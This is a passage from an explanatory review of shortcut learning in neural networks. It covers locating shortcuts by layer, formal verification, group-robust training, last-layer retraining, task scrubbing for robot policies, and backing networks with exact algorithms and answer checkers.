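*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer's input was encoded. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 intervals, and each interval was assigned its own random initial vector, so the vectors for nearby positions started out unrelated. Even after training, a linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only about 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate. With continuous coordinates and some noise in the training data, transformers that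 received a long history of positions learned to fit ellipses, while those that received only the most recent positions came to represent forces.

### Measuring each layer's part in a shortcut

Studying a network's internals can reveal an error before anyone has seen it. Quirke and Barez worked out how their addition network computed each digit, then used this to predict that it would fail on long carries. This is realistic only for small networks, since researchers understand few larger ones this well. A more modest aim is to find which layers are responsible for a known shortcut.

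In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied where shortcuts arise in four image networks by comparing training on clean data with training on skewed data. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph. The digit was random in the clean data but nearly always matched the right answer in the skewed data. A small vision transformer made errors on 3.4% of clean test images after clean training and on 17.5% after skewed training. They wanted to find where in the network the extra 14.1 percentage points of error came from.

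They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained mixed networks, in which some blocks learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data. All blocks trained at the same time, so that each could adapt to the others. If E is the error rate on clean test images, two differences measure what the early blocks contribute:

encoding = E(all skewed) − E(early blocks clean, later blocks skewed)

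forgetting = E(early blocks skewed, later blocks clean) − E(all clean)

Encoding measures how much the early blocks lead later blocks to rely on the cue. Forgetting measures how much useful information about the object the early blocks have lost, which the later blocks can't recover even with clean training.

In the vision transformer, giving just one of the four middle blocks clean training removed between 25% and 49% of the extra errors, depending on the block. The four reductions add up to about 150%, so the blocks' effects overlap. In the opposite test, giving one block skewed training in an otherwise clean network caused at most 1% of the extra errors, because the other blocks could compensate.

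When the researchers added blocks one after another from the input onwards, the second and third accounted for about 80% of the encoding. The final layer accounted for about 81% of the forgetting, meaning that clean training for that layer alone removed most of the extra errors. Most of the information about the object must therefore still have reached it. When the cue was instead a link between gender and hair color in photographs of faces, most of the encoding took place in the fifth block.

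Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods for adjusting particular layers have to suit the dataset and architecture. Their own method requires clean and skewed versions of the same data, so it can locate a shortcut only after someone has identified the cue. They studied only cues in images. Researchers could make a similar comparison for a procedure shortcut by training on data with and without the rare structure.

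### Why finding no errors is weak evidence

A million random tests would probably not include a structure that occurs in one input in ten million. Testing each structure separately works only if there are few of them. If inputs can differ in 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion combinations (2³⁰), and testing each one 1,000 times would take over a trillion runs. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to try, and they are likely to miss those nobody has thought of.

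Deliberate searches for errors can also fail. SoundnessBench, a test for programs that verify neural networks, includes networks that researchers built with known errors that standard search methods struggle to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the competition used SoundnessBench to catch programs that wrongly declare a network safe.

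When a test finds no errors, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the method finds errors that exist. For example, if newly trained adversaries had beaten every earlier version of the Go program KataGo, but a much longer effort to beat the latest version failed, that would be evidence of improvement. A perfect score on ordinary games would not show this, because earlier versions also played those games extremely well despite having the weakness.

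### Which networks can be verified

Formal verification uses a proof to cover every input in a specified set, instead of testing a sample. If there are few possible inputs, a computer can try them all, as with the 242 inputs to Mohsenvand's model, which adds one column at a time. Otherwise, a program called a verifier calculates limits on what the network can output.

For example, a verifier might have to prove that a network computing ReLU(x) − x never gives a negative output when x is between −1 and 1. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −x lies between −1 and 1, so adding these limits shows only that the output is at least −1. The verifier can then prove the claim by splitting it into two cases. If x is positive or zero, the output is x − x = 0, and if x is negative, the output is −x, which is positive.

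Each ReLU unit can double the number of cases a verifier must check, so 300 units could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of these by calculating tighter limits and splitting into cases only where necessary. In the 2026 competition, the best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, so even a claimed proof can be mistaken.

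The guarantees that come closest to ruling out rare structural cases are for very small networks. One set of problems in the competition uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Another uses control systems with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. A proof for one of these control systems covers every state within the system's limits, including unusual ones.

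For image networks, the proofs usually cover only small changes to particular images. Ladner and colleagues report that one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, the answer was correct and a verifier could prove that it would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they classified about 60% of images correctly.

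Proofs that a network is stable under small changes to its inputs do little to rule out shortcuts. A network that tells stars from moons by their location could have such a proof for every training picture, yet fail when the objects are moved. A verifier would also have to cover the pictures with moved objects, and someone would have to specify which pictures those are.

The competition's safeNLP problems have a similar limit. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses 30 numbers to decide, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks the classifier on a range of numbers that includes several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording could fall outside the range.

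KataGo's size is one obstacle to verifying it. Another is that verification requires an exact statement of what the network should output, and nobody has a simple formula for who will win from a position with an endangered ring. Addition is easier to specify because the right answer to every sum is known.

Verification of whole language models is still far off. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves properties of small circuits within transformers, but only for specified sets of inputs, and it gives a counterexample outside one of these sets. At the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it verifies only a mechanism for closing quotation marks, which the researchers built themselves instead of using the one the model had learned. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), the guarantees available for today's large models cover the software around the model, its average behavior over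 a range of prompts, or particular recorded actions, but not the worst answer the network itself could give.

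## How far such failures can be corrected

Most remedies target networks that rely on irrelevant cues, such as the background of a photograph. They work well when developers can identify in advance which combinations of cue and answer are rare. They are less reliable on new variants of those combinations, and they are hard to apply when the network has learned an incomplete procedure. If an exact algorithm exists for the step the network gets wrong, using that algorithm is more dependable.

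### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the usual test of such methods, an image task called Waterbirds. They pasted photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water, and the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists the number of training images in each of the four groups:

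| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every waterbird on land. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect it. Group-robust training, usually called group DRO (for "distributionally robust optimization"), minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

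min over θ of max over g of E[loss | g]

Here θ is the network's parameters and E[loss | g] is the average loss in group g. Suppose one rule has a loss of 0.05 on 95% of images and 3 on the other 5%, while another has a loss of 0.3 on all of them. Ordinary training favors the first rule because its average loss is lower, at about 0.2. Group-robust training favors the second because its loss on the worst group is 0.3 instead of 3.

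The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. When it trains on examples from group g, it multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over the parameters. If the worst-group loss is low, the average loss is also low for any mixture of the same groups, but this may not hold if the images within a group change.

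Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on new images. Their average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group-robust | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group-robust, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
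| Group-robust, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Group-robust training works best when something prevents the network from memorizing the training images. Without a strong penalty or early stopping, the network got every training image right, including the 56 rare ones, so even the worst group had almost no loss left to reduce. On a second task, judging hair color in photographs of celebrities, group-robust training without these measures had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%.

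The strong penalty had the opposite effect on ordinary training, lowering worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. It prevented the network from memorizing the exceptions, and 56 images had too little weight in the training loss to make the network learn a better rule.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that networks trained to classify birds often learn to recognize the bird as well as the background, and that their errors come from how the last layer weighs the two. To test this, they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. One network's accuracy on its worst group rose from 73.8% with ordinary images to 93.7% with the gray ones. For a network trained without any counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

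Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group.

For Waterbirds, the balanced images came from the validation set. The smallest groups in that set have 133 images each, so a balanced set of all four groups has 532. The new layer was trained ten times, each time on a different random selection, and the ten sets of weights were averaged.

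Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% for group-robust training in the same comparison. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected, because the background does help identify the bird as long as birds and backgrounds occur together in their usual proportions.

Retraining the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have lost. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test by Shah and colleagues in which a simple digit always accompanied a harder picture. A new last layer could still identify the harder picture well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck, unless the training data contained some exceptions to the pairing. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group accuracy on several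 benchmarks by giving the new layer features from every layer.

### Do the gains hold up?

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining had sometimes helped even without balanced data. They varied the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining improved results significantly only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. A network trained on balanced data from the start did about as well. The advantage of last-layer retraining is therefore mainly that it needs group labels for only a few hundred images and doesn't require training the whole network again.

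More recent results still show large improvements, but the size of the improvement varies with the network. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer on features from four pretrained image networks. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary training, and the averages for the robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. The main analysis excluded 33 of 200 runs for low worst-group accuracy, so it may make the methods look more dependable than they are. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that group-robust training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.1% with one version of CLIP (a network trained on images and captions) and 90.8% with a larger version.

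Success on Waterbirds also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods. Last-layer retraining ranked best on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. The difference is partly due to the benchmarks themselves, because irrelevant cues seem to contribute little to the difficulty of NICO++.

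The difficulty of the training images can matter as well as the proportions of the groups. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared small training selections from Waterbirds that all had the same mix of groups. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% when the selection favored easy images and 52.2% when it favored difficult ones.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested unseen variants most directly, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. They kept the groups the same but changed what the rarest one contained between training and testing. In the hair-color task, for example, none of the blond men in the training photographs wore glasses, but all of those in the test photographs did. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

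| Test | Group-robust training | Last-layer retraining | Jo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair color, usual test | 89.3% | 80.7% | 90.4% |
| Hair color, glasses only in the test | 59.8% | 50.3% | 72.1% |
| Colored digits, usual test | 73.1% | 59.8% | 73.6% |
| Colored digits, rarest group rotated in the test | 65.9% | 28.0% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, usual test | 90.6% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
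| Waterbirds on land: waterfowl in training, seabirds in the test | 91.7% | 89.2% | 93.7% |

Jo and colleagues' method scored 12 points higher than group-robust training on the same photographs of men with glasses, so although these photographs may be harder, that can't explain the whole drop. The method shifts the network's internal representation of each training image in the direction that raises the loss most, then trains on the shifted version. The maximum shift is proportional to 1/√n for a group of n images, so in Waterbirds, representations in the smallest group can shift about eight times as far as those in the largest.

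The Waterbirds results are less informative because the dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, group-robust training scored 94.1% on the usual test, so the 91.7% with seabirds is only a small drop.

### Crossing visual cues with robot instructions

The October 2026 robotics study *When Listening Becomes Easier* tried a remedy that requires no counterexamples. It trained robot control networks on two tasks at a time, each always paired with its own visual cue. In one simulation, the cue was the camera's viewpoint. In another, the robot moved a cube left in front of a brown background and right in front of a white one. The researchers then swapped the cues, so that the instruction called for one task and the scene matched the other.

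Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that learns to predict the task from the visual features alone, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make the prediction harder. The visual features therefore keep changing, which makes the written instruction the more stable guide to the task.

The table shows results before and after adding task scrubbing. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue.

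| Cue and network | Success on crossed trials | Shortcut rate | Success on familiar trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint, SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| Viewpoint, π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| Viewpoint, π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| Background, SmolVLA-V1 | 0% → 83% | 100% → 0% | 90% → 89% |
| Background, π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| Cup color and a towel, SmolVLA-V1 on a real robot | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

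The method usually worked, but not with π0.5. In one of that network's three training runs on the viewpoint task, the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. Architecture mattered even without the method, since SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint despite training on the same demonstrations as π0.

Penalizing the network for attending to images worked less well and left π0 with a shortcut rate of 68%. A new classifier trained after task scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so the network had learned to rely on the instruction even though the visual cue was still available.

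The researchers chose the method's strength partly by its results on crossed trials, which a developer who didn't know the cue could not do. The real-robot result comes from one training run, and every experiment used only two tasks. Still, the method has an advantage over listing groups, because developers only have to know that the instruction should determine the task, not which feature of the scene is misleading.

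### Incomplete procedures

When a network fails because it has learned an incomplete procedure, its input can't be separated into useful and misleading parts. The Go program KataGo, for example, misjudges rings of stones using the same stones that a correct judgment would depend on, so making the network ignore part of the board would not help.

The same difficulty affects the method in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which hides the parts of an image that a network relies on most and trains the network to give the same answer from what remains. For instance, a network should still recognize a goose with its head hidden. This training raised the accuracy of a CLIP network by 5.7 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 18 points on a set of images in other styles. But removing a stone from a ring, or a digit from a sum, can change the right answer.

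Group-robust training could apply to addition, since a developer can group sums by how far a carry travels. In Go, the obvious groups, positions with and without a ring, are too broad. If KataGo misjudges a type of ring that makes up only 1% of the ring positions, the group's average can hide the error, just as the overall average did before. The developer would need a separate group for each type. With 1,200 types and 56 examples of each, as in the smallest Waterbirds group, this would take only 67,200 positions. Collecting that many is feasible, but nobody has a complete list of the types.

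Retraining the last layer has a different problem, because the network may never have computed the missing step. The one-layer addition network receives input from no more than two columns to the right, so no new final layer could detect a carry from farther away. The convolutional Go network that Ju and colleagues tested seems to have held little of the information needed to judge ladders.

Some methods look for the rare examples automatically. One variant of last-layer retraining, which Hill and colleagues describe, weights each example in proportion to

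exp(−γp)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the right answer and γ is a constant. If γ is 5, an example with p = 0.05 counts 90 times as much as one with p = 0.95. This could work for addition, where a confident error on a correctly labeled sum means that the network's rule is wrong. In Go, many positions have a high loss simply because the game could go either way. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) notes this general weakness, that such signals may reflect ordinary difficulty or noise, and warns that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

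Other methods try to avoid the need for group labels by creating more varied data. *SAGE* (2026) clusters images and generates additional ones. On a test with backgrounds absent from the training data, its worst-group accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 64.2% for ordinary training. But generating images of familiar objects in new settings is much easier than generating Go positions that expose an unknown error and labeling them correctly.

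General penalties on a network's parameters don't solve shortcut learning. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that if a real feature and a shortcut always occur together, a penalty that favors using few features may keep either one. A penalty that shrinks all the weights reduces the shortcut's influence but can weaken the real feature too.

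The data may also contain too little information for any method to succeed. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study methods that compare data from several sources and keep the features whose relation to the answer stays the same. They prove, for a simplified linear model, that if the irrelevant features behave the same way in every source, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are right. When the sources do differ, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference under certain conditions, so doubling the difference cuts that number to about a quarter. A few very different sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. By analogy, adding millions of ordinary games would help KataGo less than adding a modest number with unfamiliar kinds of ring.

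*Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) points out that most of these remedies assume a fixed set of possible answers, such as "waterbird" and "landbird", and don't carry over directly to continuous quantities. This is another problem for protein models, because the position of a ligand's atoms is continuous.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on known failures | Effect on unseen variants | What it requires |
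|---|---|---|---|
| More rare examples | Usually removes most of them | Helped with some new sentence types, but new kinds of ring still beat KataGo | Someone to find the failures first |
| Group-robust training or a new last layer | Large gains for the listed groups | Much weaker when a group's contents change | Group labels, at least for a small set |
| A different architecture | Removes those that the old design caused | Recurrent networks made no errors on flip-flop memory, but a transformer still misjudged rings | Knowing what the old design lacks |
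| Supervised intermediate steps | Very effective in small experiments | A sorting network handled lists eight times as long as those in training | A known procedure |
| More computation per answer | Helps if the error shows up within a few steps | Helps without anyone naming the variant, up to a limit | Time, and a reliable way to judge intermediate results |

Adding rare examples to the training data is often the best first step, because it is simple and can be used with any network. But it mainly corrects failures that developers already know about. Even for flip-flop memory, where it was the best remedy for transformers, most training runs still produced models that made some errors.

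A better architecture, supervised steps, or training examples chosen to suit the network can correct failures that nobody has listed, because they change which rule the network learns. For example, two-layer transformers learned to follow paths after researchers removed training graphs with paths too long for them. All of these methods depend on understanding the task well. Nobody can write down every step of judging an endangered ring, as the sorting network's designers could for insertion sort.

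Giving a network more computation when it runs can correct some failures without retraining. This largely corrected KataGo's habit of giving away two stones but helped much less with rings of stones, where the harm from a mistake can come many moves later.

### Handing the problem to an exact algorithm

If an exact algorithm exists, a system can use the network to recognize the problem and the algorithm to solve it. For example, the logic puzzles that BERT failed on have at most 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so forward chaining needs at most about 30 rounds, or 3,600 rule checks. A computer does this in a fraction of a second and solves every puzzle correctly, regardless of the number of rules or how the puzzle was generated.

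An algorithm added to correct a shortcut must solve the part of the problem that the network gets wrong. In Go, ordinary code can easily count the liberties of a ring of stones. It starts from one stone, moves to adjacent stones of the same color, and records the stones and liberties it has visited, so it counts each liberty only once, in a loop as well as a chain. But KataGo already receives such counts and still misjudges rings, because the count alone doesn't settle who wins the fight. The exact information it receives about ladders is more useful because it includes the outcome of the sequence.

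The algorithm also needs the right input. To decide whether "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor", a system could translate both sentences into logic and give them to a theorem prover. If a network that ignores word order translates both as "the doctor paid the actor", the prover will correctly derive one translation from the other, and the system will wrongly answer yes. The shortcut is then in the translation instead of the reasoning. This may make it easier to find, because a person can read the translation and see the mistake.

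Addition avoids most of this difficulty because a program can use the digits directly. Mohsenvand's system, which adds one column at a time, still depends on code that lines up the numbers and carries digits. A language model that uses a calculator likewise has to copy long numbers correctly and call the calculator when it is needed.

### Checking the network's answer

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To check whether a network has correctly sorted 16 numbers, a program makes 15 comparisons between neighbors and confirms that the output contains the original numbers. Both checks are necessary because a network that always output the numbers from 1 to 16 in order would pass the first one.

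A program needs supporting evidence to check some answers without solving the whole problem itself. If a network classifies two points in a graph as connected, it can also supply a path, and the program checks each step. If it classifies them as not connected, it can divide all the graph's points into two sets, with one of the two points in each, and the program confirms that no line joins the sets.

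When an answer fails the check, the system can fall back on a slower exact method. Suppose the network costs 1 unit of computation per input, the check 0.1 and the exact method 100. If the network fails on a share e of inputs, the average cost is

1 + 0.1 + 100e

At an error rate of 0.05%, the system needs 1.15 units of computation, so guaranteeing correct answers adds very little. If the system moves to a setting where the network fails half the time, it needs 51.1 units, and an opponent who can make the network fail every time can raise this to 101.1. The answers are still correct, but the system becomes slow, which could matter in a timed game or for a robot that has to react quickly.

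Rerunning the network takes less computation than falling back on an exact method. It helps with random errors but much less with errors caused by shortcuts, since the network is likely to repeat them.

### Where no exact algorithm is available

Go has exact rules but no practical exact method for judging every position. Deciding who wins on boards of unlimited size is PSPACE-hard, so an algorithm that is fast on every position almost certainly doesn't exist. A 19-by-19 board is finite, but the number of possibilities is still enormous. If each player has ten reasonable moves at every turn, a 20-move fight has 10²⁰ possible sequences. The best possible pruning would reduce this to roughly 2 × 10¹⁰, and the search would also have to include every important move. Exact search is therefore realistic for small, enclosed fights but not for a ring that involves half the board.

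A program can check whether a protein model's predictions meet some necessary conditions, such as that atoms don't overlap. The overlap check would have caught several of the predictions for altered pockets. But a ligand can fit into a pocket without overlap and still not bind there. Physical simulations give a better indication of binding, although they use approximate forces and take far more computation than a prediction. A drug developer who needs to be sure has to measure the binding in a laboratory, which is the work the model was meant to reduce.
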